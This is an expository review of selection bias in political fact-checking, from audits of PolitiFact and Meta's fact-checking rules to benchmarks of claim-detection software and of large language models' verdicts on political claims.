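A different kind of audit counts how often fact-checkers examine each politician, including those they never check. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) did this for every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, using PolitiFact's articles, in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*. After adjusting for factors such as leadership posts, media coverage, social media activity and the quality of the news sites that members linked to, they estimated that Republicans received 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more, so there is little sign of a party difference in either direction. Leaders received about two more checks a year than other members.

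Most members of Congress received no PolitiFact checks during those four years. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont received more than all the members from 22 states combined. Vermont, West Virginia and Wisconsin have 2.5% of the American population, but their members received 23% of the checks. PolitiFact did not check anyone representing Nebraska or Arkansas in Congress.

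This is good evidence that PolitiFact did not single out Republican members for more checks. It does not show whether the ratings give a fair picture of each party, because equal numbers of checks can still produce unequal records. In the earlier example, fact-checkers checked 140 of Party A's claims. If they checked 15% of Party B's false claims and 13.75% of its true ones, they would also check 140. False claims would make up 21% of Party B's checked claims, compared with 43% of Party A's.

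### Comparing fact-checkers with one another

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing fact-checkers who cover the same politicians. Any difference in honesty between the parties is the same for all of these fact-checkers, so it cannot explain why they choose different claims to check.

Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Both Judge and Party?*, applied this idea to the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, using their articles up to July 2021. All six were attached to media outlets and had committed to non-partisanship. They were less likely to check people and organisations whose politics matched their outlet's. This is stronger evidence of political selection than any of the PolitiFact counts. The study does not identify which of the six, if any, chose neutrally. The cause could also be the audience as much as the staff, since readers of left-leaning and right-leaning papers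 may ask about different claims.

American studies have found that fact-checkers differ more in what they check than in what they conclude. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's ratings of Donald Trump with a Washington Post database of 30,573 claims, in which the Post had tried to record every false or misleading claim he made as president. PolitiFact had rated 513 of Trump's statements half true or worse, and 116 of those (22.6%) were missing from the Post's database. Two coders matched statements by wording, topic and date, so they may have missed some pairs. Even so, the Post seems to have left out many claims that PolitiFact thought worth checking.

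Fact-checkers who do not aim for completeness overlap much less. Markowitz and colleagues randomly selected 100 of PolitiFact's checks of Trump and found that Snopes had covered eight of the claims and FactCheck.org 21. Neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a claim was true. Fact-checkers disagreed more about how misleading a false claim was. The Post's and PolitiFact's severity ratings had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) found 749 matching claims in 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact. After adjusting the verdicts to make them comparable, it found only one conflict.

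These figures probably overstate how well fact-checkers would agree in general. Two organisations are most likely to check the same claim when it is famous, and famous claims may be easier to research. As Uscinski argued, agreement could also reflect a shared bias. But if verdicts differ so little, the archive used to train a tool will mainly affect which claims the tool picks.

### What a random sample would add

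Ratings cannot settle the argument because they provide too few numbers. For each party, a reader can count the "false" verdicts and the "true" ones. Even if the reader also knew how many claims the party had made, there would be only two equations for three unknowns, *p*, *f* and *t*.

MinnPost (2011), discussing Ostermeier's audit, suggested that a critic could also prove selection bias by showing that PolitiFact concentrated on Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones. That evidence would be useful, but gathering it takes a lot of work, and people would disagree about which claims were similar.

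Researchers could avoid that judgement by estimating *p* directly from a random sample. They would collect everything the candidates said in a given period, list the factual claims, and check every claim in a random sample of that list. Where the wording allowed, they would hide the speaker's name from the people giving the verdicts. If the sample showed that 20% of each party's claims were false, while a fact-checking site's published shares were 43% and 27%, the site's *f*/*t* would have to be 3 for one party and 1.5 for the other, which would prove the critics right.

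With 400 claims per party and a true share near 20%, such a study would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. At a day per claim, the 800 checks would take one person more than three years. Greene and colleagues make the more modest proposal that fact-checkers add some claims from a random sample of members of Congress, drawn from every state and level of seniority. They also want fact-checkers to record which statements they considered and why they judged each one checkable or not. Fifty random checks would leave a margin of about 11 points, which is too wide to compare parties after one year, but the results would be more useful after several.

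Software could make sampling less work if it chose claims by lottery. Higher-scoring claims would be more likely to be chosen, but every claim would have some chance, which the tool would record. An analyst could then correct for the selection by giving more weight to claims that had been unlikely to be chosen. A claim with a one in ten chance would count ten times, to represent itself and nine similar claims that were not chosen. This correction is impossible when a tool takes only the 20 highest-scoring claims, because the rest had no chance of being chosen.

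A random sample also has limits. It gives a slip about a date the same weight as a false claim about a war, and researchers must decide whether to count a line repeated at 40 rallies once or 40 times. Adair's answer to the critics, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, was "We are journalists, not social scientists." That is a fair defence of choosing claims for their news value, but not of presenting the totals as a measure of how often a politician is accurate. A newsroom can keep choosing newsworthy claims if it stops publishing the totals or publishes results from a random sample beside them.

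### Claims excluded by rule

Some claims are excluded before any person or program ranks them. Meta pays outside organisations to fact-check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, posts predicted to be misinformation go to these organisations, but politicians' speech is not eligible. PolitiFact, which took part in the American programme, explained that fact-checkers used their own editorial standards to choose from the posts Meta showed them. If they found a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people.

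The exemption covers a politician's words and any photo or video clearly labelled as coming from the politician or campaign, according to Poynter (2022). Meta defines politicians as candidates for office, current office holders, many of their senior appointees, and parties and their leaders. If a candidate makes a false claim about factory jobs and an ordinary user repeats it, the user's post could be labelled "false" but the candidate's could not. In the formula, *f* and *t* are both zero for politicians, so they have no record in the programme.

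Meta's stated reason, quoted by Poynter, is that politicians' words already receive more scrutiny than anyone else's, especially in established democracies with a free press. This is true of party leaders but much less true of ordinary legislators. Greene and colleagues found that most members of Congress went four years without a single PolitiFact check. Meta also argued that limiting political speech would leave people less informed about what their representatives say, which is a better argument against hiding a politician's posts than against adding a fact-check to them.

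*When politicians make claims, we are journalists* is a study of how fact-checkers in the European Union deal with the rule, based on 20 interviews and a survey with 23 EU respondents. Many interviewees rejected Meta's reasoning and said they still checked politicians on their own websites. Over 70% of the survey respondents working in Meta's programme said their organisation checked politicians often or very often. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that the rule mostly affects where a fact-check appears. That still matters because someone who sees a false claim on Facebook may never visit a fact-checker's site.

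It is also hard to tell who the exemption covers. One interviewee complained that people in their country could avoid being rated just by running for a local council. When fact-checkers raised this, Meta told them they could still rate people who had never held office, or whose party had never won a seat, at least until an election was called. Under that version of the rule, a fringe candidate becomes exempt just as the campaign begins.

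In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States, citing "too much political bias". PolitiFact's ratings of politicians are poor evidence for or against that charge, since politicians were exempt from Meta's programme. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, describes the replacement as Community Notes, in which users write short corrections to posts. Meta still relied on professional fact-checkers outside the United States.

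Meta's Community Notes programme passes the choice of claims to users, first to those who write notes and then to those who rate them. Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, which makes notes on the most divisive claims harder to publish. According to Meta figures reported in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026), more than 1.4 million contributors produced over 50,000 published notes in the first year and a half, or about one for every 28 contributors. Mündges adds that only about 10% of notes get published on X, which has a similar programme.

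Users also seem to choose different posts from professionals. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This figure measures only overlap, since users may have corrected other false posts that the website missed. It still suggests that if notes replaced professional fact-checking, most of the posts that professionals debunk would go without a correction. Meta began testing this replacement in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

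### Which groups a ranking serves

Selection also affects the people who hear a claim and the people it is about. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, describe who is harmed when software checks one group's claims too little or too much. If it checks too little, the public receives worse information, and false statements about a person or community go uncorrected. Speakers whose claims are checked too much face more scrutiny than others, which does them little harm if every verdict is right. But an unreliable checker will give more wrong verdicts to a group whose claims it checks more often.

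Treatment that benefits a politician can therefore harm the politician's supporters. Neumann and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which reportedly loosened some of its standards after conservatives complained that its misinformation labels were biased. The change spared some conservative sources but left conservative readers more exposed to false posts.

Neumann and colleagues also criticise definitions of check-worthiness based on what interests the "general public". Snopes, for instance, has said that it writes about whatever the greatest number of readers are asking about. A false message telling naturalised citizens that they need extra documents to vote could keep thousands of people from the polls in a close race and still rank below a celebrity rumour, because most readers have no reason to ask about it. To detect such failures, Neumann and colleagues recommend comparing the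 share of check-worthy claims that a tool misses for each group. The comparison works only if the list of check-worthy claims was not itself based on majority interest.

Once a tool has detected a claim, searching archives of past fact-checks can make the problem worse. Neumann and colleagues counted 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America and 19 per billion in Asia. A tool that looks for earlier checks will find fewer of them for claims that matter mainly to people in Asia, even if it detects claims perfectly.

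Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, used a simulation to test different ways of ranking claims. In a real network of Twitter followers, they identified a majority community with about 75% of the users, a minority community and a small group of experts. Simulated users posted true and false claims about two topics, one more important to the majority and the other to the minority. A model scored each claim by multiplying how check-worthy it was likely to seem by how far it was likely to spread. Simulated fact-checkers then examined the top-scoring claims, and any they found false disappeared from the network.

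The benefit to each community was the improvement in its members' beliefs, with more weight on the topics that mattered to them. When fact-checkers took the highest-scoring claims overall, the average benefit was 0.035 for the majority and 0.018 for the minority, a ratio of 1.94. When they took the same number of claims from each topic, the majority's benefit fell to 0.029 and the minority's rose to 0.022, a ratio of 1.32. Because the majority was much larger, the average benefit across the network fell by about a sixth, from 0.030 to 0.025.

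More varied training data did not have the same effect. Neumann and Wolczynski also trained the model on equal numbers of popular claims from each community, instead of the most popular claims overall. Both communities gained, but the majority gained more, which raised the ratio from 1.33 to 1.86. A newsroom that wants to serve smaller groups may therefore do better to change how it uses a ranking than to change the training data.

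The exact ratios should not be applied to a real election. Neumann and Wolczynski use them to rank the methods, and the simulation makes the task easier for every method than it would be in practice. The software always has the correct topic for each claim, and a false claim disappears as soon as fact-checkers identify it. There are also only two topics, so dividing the checks between them is easy. A newsroom covering an election would have to decide whether immigration and border security are one topic or two, and that decision would change how many checks each party's favourite subjects received.

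Fact-checkers could also rank claims by the harm they might do. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) reports interviews in which fact-checkers described what makes a claim urgent, and turns their answers into a questionnaire for setting priorities. It also found that fact-checkers' working methods were still new and not standardised. A questionnaire would at least make the reasons for a choice visible, although people will disagree about how harmful a claim is. *Diverse, but Divisive* (2024) suggests that when there is no agreed standard for the right outcome, a fair process for choosing claims may matter more than the final list. The same paper found that LLMs can exaggerate how much men and women differ in their opinions about the harms of misinformation, which is a problem if LLMs are used to answer on behalf of different groups.

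## Tests of software that picks claims to check

A claim detector scores every sentence by how much it deserves checking. Researchers test detectors by comparing these scores with human judgements, so the results depend on whose judgements they use. The best-documented example is ClaimBuster, which a team at the University of Texas at Arlington began building in December 2014. It scored the 2016 American presidential debates live, and Hassan, Arslan and colleagues described it in 2017 in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*.

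### How ClaimBuster scores a sentence

In *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020) released a collection of 23,533 sentences spoken by candidates in the presidential debates since 1960. The team paid people to sort the sentences into three groups: check-worthy, factual but unimportant, and non-factual. "I was Governor of Georgia for four years," for example, is factual but unimportant. The sorters judged about 24% of the sentences check-worthy, 10% factual but unimportant and 66% non-factual.

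Of the 405 coders, 91% were students. About one sentence in ten was a hidden test whose label three experts had agreed on. Confusing a check-worthy sentence with a non-factual one added 2.5 points to a coder's penalty, any other mistake added 0.7, and a correct answer subtracted 0.2. Coders counted as top quality if their total was zero or less and they had labelled at least 50 sentences. They could get up to 22% of the tests wrong if every mistake was minor, but only 7% if every mistake was serious. The 101 coders who qualified were wrong 5% of the time, and a sentence normally needed matching labels from at least two of them.

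The software then turned each sentence into about 6,600 numbers, called features. The features recorded the sentence's length, how positive or negative it sounded, which words it contained, and how many times each part of speech and each type of name appeared. For a sentence about the budget surplus and the "five trillion" debt when President Bush took office, the features included three past-tense verbs, two number words and one person's name. Past-tense verbs were the most useful feature for telling the groups apart, followed by number words.

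ClaimBuster used a support vector machine, a program that finds the boundary that best separates check-worthy sentences from the rest. It converted a sentence's position relative to that boundary into a score from 0 to 1. The team divided 8,231 labelled sentences into four parts, trained the model on three and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every part. Precision was 72% and recall 67%. Training on more sentences, up to 20,000, made little difference. The model correctly classified 93% of the non-factual sentences but only 24% of the unimportant factual ones, which lie between the non-factual and check-worthy sentences and are the most ambiguous.

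### One ranked list with two scores

A busy newsroom will read only the top of a ranking, so researchers also report precision among the highest-scoring sentences. In past presidential debates, all of ClaimBuster's top 25 sentences were check-worthy, as were 94% of its top 100 and 68% of its top 500. It did worse on a set of 1,000 political tweets, which differ from debate speech and included only 39 that were check-worthy. Five of its top ten tweets and 19 of its top 100 were check-worthy.

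Suppose a detector ranks the 1,000 sentences of a debate. Trained coders have marked 240 of them as check-worthy, including nine of the detector's top ten, so its precision in the top ten is 90%. A fact-checking organisation has checked 20 of the 1,000, including three of the same ten, so the detector's precision against the organisation's choices is 30%.

The lower score is arguably more impressive when compared with chance. Ten sentences picked at random would include an average of 2.4 of the coders' choices but only 0.2 of the organisation's. The detector does about four times better than chance at matching the coders and 15 times better at matching the organisation. Neither score would change if all ten sentences came from one candidate.

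Mean average precision, another common score, covers the whole ranking. It takes the precision at each position where a check-worthy sentence appears, averages those figures for each debate, and then averages the results across debates. If the organisation's three sentences ranked first, fourth and tenth, their figures would be 100%, 50% and 30%. The other 17 check-worthy sentences, further down the list, would add lower figures.

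### ClaimBuster and the professionals in 2016

ClaimBuster's team compared its scores with the choices of CNN and PolitiFact in 21 primary debates. Sentences that CNN checked scored higher on average than the rest (0.433 against 0.258), as did those that PolitiFact checked (0.438 against 0.258). But both averages for checked sentences were below 0.5, the team's threshold for a highly check-worthy claim. A newsroom that read only sentences above the threshold would probably have missed many of the claims that CNN and PolitiFact checked. It would also have had 1,260 sentences to read, while the two organisations together published 342 verdicts.

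Patwari, Goldwasser and Bagchi (2017) ran a harder test, comparing the software's picks with the statements the broadcaster NPR chose to check in the three presidential debates and one vice-presidential debate of 2016. ClaimBuster found 15% of the statements NPR had checked, and 23% of the statements it flagged were among NPR's choices. Their own system, Tathya, found 25%, and 19% of the statements it flagged were among NPR's choices. ClaimBuster had found 67% of the sentences its own coders considered check-worthy, so most of what it had learned from them did not carry over to NPR's choices.

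### Coders' labels and fact-checkers' labels

The coders judged every sentence directly, including true ones that no journalist would have written about, so their labels don't depend on how many staff a newsroom has. A model trained on these labels reproduces guesses, made mostly by students, about what the general public would want to know. Those guesses also depend on when the coders made them. Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, note that ClaimBuster's coders chose claims by recent candidates more often than claims by earlier ones. Researchers still use the three-group scheme. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), for example, applies it to hate speech.

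Other datasets take their labels from fact-checkers' published choices. These labels record real editorial decisions, but they also count every unchecked sentence as unimportant. FactCheck.org's staff look for statements they suspect are wrong and ask the speaker for evidence. According to Allein and Moens, if the evidence holds up, the claim does not appear on the site as checked. A model trained on the site's articles therefore also learns to treat important claims that turned out to be true as not worth checking. This may make it better at finding doubtful claims, which a newsroom might want.

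In *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019) measured how far nine outlets, including CNN, PolitiFact and The New York Times, agreed on which claims to check in the four general-election debates of 2016. Of 5,415 sentences, 880 were chosen by at least one outlet, 492 by only one, 57 by five or more, and one by all nine. The nine outlets could not have agreed on very many sentences, because The Washington Post chose only 95, while NPR chose 371.

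The outlets agreed more often than chance would predict, however. If each had picked the same number of sentences at random, about 1,460 sentences would have been picked by at least one outlet, and about 15 by three or more. The actual number picked by three or more was 197. The outlets evidently shared some idea of what to check, although part of the agreement may arise only because some sentences contained no factual claim.

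With so little overlap, it is hard to say which of a detector's choices are mistakes. Gencheva and colleagues list "Five million people lost their homes" as a false alarm because no outlet had checked it. They also cite two sentences in which Trump called a trade agreement one of the worst ever. Outlets had checked only one, so the model was counted wrong on both. Patwari and colleagues showed two students a sample of 1,177 sentences from primary debates, with the outlets' choices marked, and asked them to find similar sentences that also deserved checking. The students agreed on another 145. If the sample was typical of the dataset, the outlets had chosen only about 72 of the 1,177.

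The choice of outlet used for training data can also affect how a model treats the parties. In the primary debates that Patwari and colleagues studied, The Washington Post checked 2.4% of Democratic statements and 0.8% of Republican ones, while PolitiFact checked 0.6% and 0.8%, respectively. Some of the difference between the outlets may come from which debates each covered most thoroughly. But in training data based only on the Post's choices, Democratic statements would be labeled check-worthy at three times the rate of Republican ones, while data based on PolitiFact's would have a smaller gap in the other direction.

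Combining outlets' choices helps a model find claims that some outlet would check, but is less useful for predicting what a particular outlet would check. On average, about seven of the top ten sentences picked by Gencheva and colleagues' best model had been checked by at least one outlet, but only three or four by PolitiFact and fewer than one by CNN. Training on a single outlet's choices usually did no better, perhaps because four debates contain too few examples from one outlet. *It Takes Nine to Smell a Rat* (2019) continued this work on predicting several fact-checkers' choices.

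### The CheckThat! competitions

CheckThat! is an annual set of competitions in which research teams train systems on shared data and the organisers score the systems on new examples. In the first edition, teams had to rank sentences from American political debates and speeches by priority for checking, according to *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (2018). The labels came from FactCheck.org's articles and covered 282 of the 8,946 sentences. Allein and Moens report that the best mean average precision was 0.13 in 2018 and 0.17 in 2019.

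Mean average precision depends on the share of sentences that are check-worthy, so these scores cannot be compared directly with the much higher 0.43 that Gencheva and colleagues reported for their model. In their data, 16% of sentences counted as check-worthy, compared with 3% in the 2018 competition, and a random ranking scored 0.16.

From 2020 the competition turned mainly to social media posts, and by 2022 it covered six languages. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 scores for Arabic and Dutch posts and English debate sentences. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A program that flags every item has perfect recall, so its F1 is a useful minimum standard, and the counts of check-worthy items are enough to calculate it.

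| | Arabic | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the test | 610 | 1,000 | 341 |
| Check-worthy items | 218 | 397 | 88 |
| Best F1 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The best English system was useful by this standard, but the best Arabic one barely beat a program that makes no choices. The Arabic test posts were about the war in Gaza, which began after the organisers had collected the training data. This is one of the few tests on an unfamiliar political topic, and the result is discouraging. However, there was no English test on the war, so the effect of the topic can't be separated from that of the language.

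The English score of 0.80 does not mean that detectors had improved almost fivefold since 2019, because the organisers had changed the measure and replaced FactCheck.org's choices with the ClaimBuster coders' labels in the English training data. The coders marked many more sentences as check-worthy than FactCheck.org did, and probably did so more consistently.

The 2024 edition of the CheckThat! lab was the last to include a task on choosing claims. The 2025 tasks included detecting subjective language, restating claims in a standard form and checking numerical claims, according to *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (2025). In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) set three tasks for the latest edition: finding the scientific papers that posts refer to, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing full fact-checking articles. They note that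 experts have repeatedly stressed the importance of deciding what to check, but none of the three tasks tests this.

### Large language models

A developer can ask an LLM which claims to check without first training it on thousands of labels. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since replaced by newer models, a description of check-worthiness and six examples, then tested them on 2,740 ClaimBuster sentences from the 2016 debates. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.69 for check-worthy sentences, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.63. A smaller model that a start-up had trained for this task and already used in its product had 0.51.

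ClaimBuster's 2017 model had scored 0.70 on older debates. The comparison is loose because the sentences differ, but it is surprising that far more capable models did no better. Part of the reason may be that Amatya and colleagues told the LLMs to favour high-stakes and numerical claims about society, whereas the coders who labelled the sentences had thought about what the public would want to know. An LLM could follow its instructions well and still disagree with the coders. The LLMs' scores may also be too high, since the dataset has been public since 2020 and both models' training data run into 2025, so that data may include the answers.

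Amatya and colleagues then corrected the scores using human labels. For each new sentence, their program finds the most similar sentences that people have already labelled, calculates the average difference between those labels and the model's scores, and adds it to the new score. When the program used ten similar sentences, F1 rose to about 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 0.70 for GPT-5.2.

Corrections of this kind can also lower the score of a claim that is worth checking. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave 0.80 to a debate sentence about African-American communities "being decimated", which the coders had also marked as check-worthy. A correction based on three similar sentences lowered the score to 0.07. The labelled sentences came from the 2012 debates, so the method moves a model's scores towards coders' judgments of older claims. It has few relevant examples to use when a campaign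 raises a new subject.

The largest recent test across languages is *MultiCW*, by Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026). It has 123,722 texts in 16 languages, plus 27,761 in Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch for testing models on languages absent from their training examples. Three models trained on the dataset consistently beat 15 LLMs that had received instructions but no examples. The same group found a similar advantage for trained models over GPT-4 in *Multilingual and Multi-topical Benchmark of Fine-tuned Language models and Large Language Models* (2023).

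The way Hyben and colleagues built the 2026 dataset probably exaggerates the advantage of training. The check-worthy texts in formal style came from fact-checks, while the other formal texts came from Wikipedia. In Italian, Macedonian and Burmese, the informal texts that were not check-worthy were machine translations of American debate sentences. A trained model could therefore score well by recognising Wikipedia's style or signs of machine translation, without learning anything about importance. An LLM given no examples could not learn these clues. The four additional languages also covered much the same mix of topics as the other 16, so the test provides little evidence of how well the models would handle new political issues.

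LLMs have done better elsewhere. The system that won the Dutch part of CheckThat! in 2024 used only LLMs given instructions and examples, with no separately trained detector. A newsroom's safest course is to label a few hundred sentences from its country's current campaign and test both approaches on them.

### Differences by party, speaker and topic

No one appears to have published a test of whether claim detectors make more mistakes about one party, politician or political topic than another. This is a serious gap for software meant for election campaigns, because a detector with good overall recall could still miss most of one candidate's important claims.

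In the ClaimBuster papers, coders marked 27% of Democratic candidates' sentences as check-worthy and 22% of Republicans'. In the 2016 primary debates, ClaimBuster scored 6.7% of Democratic sentences and 5.1% of Republican ones above 0.5. Neither gap is evidence of error, because Democrats may have made more specific claims. A clearer sign of a possible problem is that social issues, which include abortion, made up about 9% of the claims that CNN and PolitiFact checked but only about 2% of ClaimBuster's high-scoring sentences. The shares for the economy, immigration and crime were similar in both. A detector that relies on numbers and past-tense verbs could easily undervalue arguments about social issues, although the paper reports no test of that explanation.

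Some models can also use the speaker's identity directly. The one by Gencheva and colleagues combines it with other context, such as applause and mentions of an opponent. Adding context raised precision among the ten top-ranked claims from 50% to about 73%. Some of that improvement may have come from learning which speakers journalists prefer to check. That knowledge would be of little use in the next campaign, and relying on it would be unfair to the candidates concerned.

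Systems that use recordings have the same problem, because they can recognize a speaker by voice. In *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data*, adding audio to the transcript raised mean average precision only from 0.37 to 0.38. Donald Trump spoke 29% of the sentences in the training data but 51% of the check-worthy ones. In the test data, he spoke 278 of the 291 check-worthy sentences, so a test that is supposed to cover many speakers shows almost nothing about how well the system would find anyone else's claims.

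Researchers could measure recall separately for each party, because the ClaimBuster dataset gives the speaker and party for every sentence. The 2016 test used by Amatya and colleagues has 725 check-worthy sentences. If each of the two candidates spoke about half of them, researchers could detect a gap in recall of roughly seven percentage points or more. Detecting a smaller gap would require more debates, and the result would still depend on the coders having judged both parties by the same standard.

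### Agreement with past choices

All of these tests reward a detector for making the same choices that people made before. Suppose the candidates in a state election make five false claims about water quality and no fact-checker covers them. A detector that flags all five would score lower on precision than one that ignores them. A newsroom that picked its software by this score would choose the detector that misses the same claims the newsroom missed, and retraining the detector on the results would make the omissions worse.

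Trained coders can avoid this mistake because they would read the water claims whether or not a journalist had. But they see a sentence with at most a few lines of context, and they may not know that a claim has been circulating for weeks or that a local vote depends on it. Their agreement with three experts shows that they applied the instructions consistently, but not that the instructions describe what voters need to know.

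A better test would give journalists sentences that the detector ranked highly, sentences that fact-checkers chose, and sentences picked at random, without revealing how each was chosen. The journalists would research all of them and record which were false or misleading and which could have affected voters' decisions. This would give a detector credit for finding a claim worth checking that fact-checkers had missed. It would take far longer than comparing the detector's choices with the fact-checkers', and people from different parties would still need to judge importance, since journalists can overlook the same things.

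## Tests of software that judges political claims

Researchers test a model's verdicts by giving it claims that professionals have already checked and counting how often the verdicts match. In 2026, LLMs still did badly on recent claims, even with web search. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six LLMs on claims that English-language fact-checkers covered between October and December 2025. Each model searched the web and chose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, had macro F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.56 out of a possible 1, while GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.39. Not all the claims were political, and models released since then may do better.

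These scores of 0.39 to 0.56 exclude claims that the models could probably have judged from memory. One claim in the collection was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. He was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so an LLM could reject the claim using facts it learned in training. To find such claims, He and colleagues had each model write a fact-check without searching, then compared its evidence with the evidence in the professional's article. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely on all three measures of similarity for 17% to 29% of the 901 claims. Every model scored higher on the claims it seemed to know. The reported scores come from the 154 claims that none of the measures flagged for any model.

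### How macro F1 treats rare verdicts

Fact-checkers had refuted 105 of those 154 claims, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 68% of the time. None of the six models did as well; their accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%. Such a program would still have a low macro F1 score.

Suppose fact-checkers have rated 100 claims, and a model rates the same ones.

| Verdict | Fact-checkers' total | Model's total | Same claim, same verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
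|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 70 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 77% | 0.83 |
| Half true | 20 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 0.44 |
| True | 10 | 15 | 4 | 27% | 40% | 0.32 |

The model's verdict matches the fact-checkers' on 68 claims. Its macro F1, the unweighted average of the last column, is 0.53. A program that always answers "false" matches on 70 claims, but its F1 is 0.82 for that verdict and zero for the other two, so its macro F1 is 0.27.

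Models can also rank differently on accuracy and macro F1. In the test by He and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 64%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro F1 with an accuracy of 55%. Small gaps in macro F1 mean little in this test, because only 19 of the 154 claims were "supported" and each one changes the recall for that verdict by about five points.

In a test against PolitiFact's ratings, more than half of the claims that GPT-5.4 classified as true were false, partly because few of the claims tested were true. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used the model to score how misleading 2,159 claims were, then divided the scores into two groups, true and false. The model recognised 91% of the 1,958 claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but only 66% of those rated true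 or mostly true. It therefore classified about 180 false claims as true, compared with about 130 true claims that it classified correctly. Macro F1 was 0.725, which may be slightly too high because the cutoff between the two groups came from the same data.

### Six verdicts from PolitiFact

The most detailed test on political claims used older models. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 LLMs from 2024 and early 2025 on 6,137 claims collected from PolitiFact's archive up to October 2024. Each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information", whereas most such tests use two to four verdicts. The models received each claim with its source, which was sometimes a politician and sometimes just "Facebook posts".

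In a second round, the models also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise about 24,000 articles, and a search program picked the six summaries most similar to each claim. The table gives the lowest and highest macro F1 in each group of models.

| Models | Claim and speaker only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (9 models) | 0.14–0.32 | 0.38–0.90 |
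| Reasoning, no web search (4) | 0.27–0.38 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Google, with web search (2) | 0.25–0.27 | 0.87–0.88 |
| OpenAI, with web search (2) | 0.57–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

The groups add up to 17 because DeVerna and colleagues tested two Google models both with and without search.

Standard models were poor at predicting PolitiFact's ratings. GPT-4o matched the rating on 27% of the claims, while answering "False" every time would have matched on 31%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were seldom much better. Web search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.26 to 0.76, but Google's models scored slightly lower with search and almost never cited a web page.

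The six-rating scale explains part of the low scores. Macro F1 counts an answer as wrong whether the model confuses False with Pants on Fire or with True, so GPT-4o's score of 0.26 does not mean that it usually mistook true claims for false ones. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3, a much weaker model, was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only choices were true and false.

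### What the high scores measure

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation of LLMs is whether they have the right information, not how they reason about it. But the scores around 0.90 don't show that the problem is solved. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries included the article about the claim being tested 98% of the time, so a model only had to recognise the right summary and copy its last few words to score well.

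Looking up an existing check is still useful, but the experiment made this easier than it would be in a campaign because the program searched for each claim using PolitiFact's own wording.

OpenAI's search models could take a similar shortcut even without the summaries. About 45% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim, so their scores of 0.57 and 0.76 also depend partly on finding a journalist's existing work.

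If a candidate makes the claim about 40,000 factory jobs for the first time in a debate and nobody has checked it, the search program will return six summaries about other claims, perhaps including one about factory jobs in another state. DeVerna and colleagues told the models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but in the few cases where the right article was missing, the models often gave a verdict anyway. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, because a related article can contain the answer. DeVerna and colleagues did not test newly made claims and list this among the study's limitations.

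AVeriTeC, a set of claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, is a better test of reasoning because its evidence is meant not to reveal the verdict. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that LLM systems choose the right one of its four verdicts for 54% to 73% of claims when they find their own evidence, and for more than 81% when they receive evidence that people collected. This supports the view that finding evidence is a major obstacle, but models given good evidence can still get nearly one verdict in five wrong.

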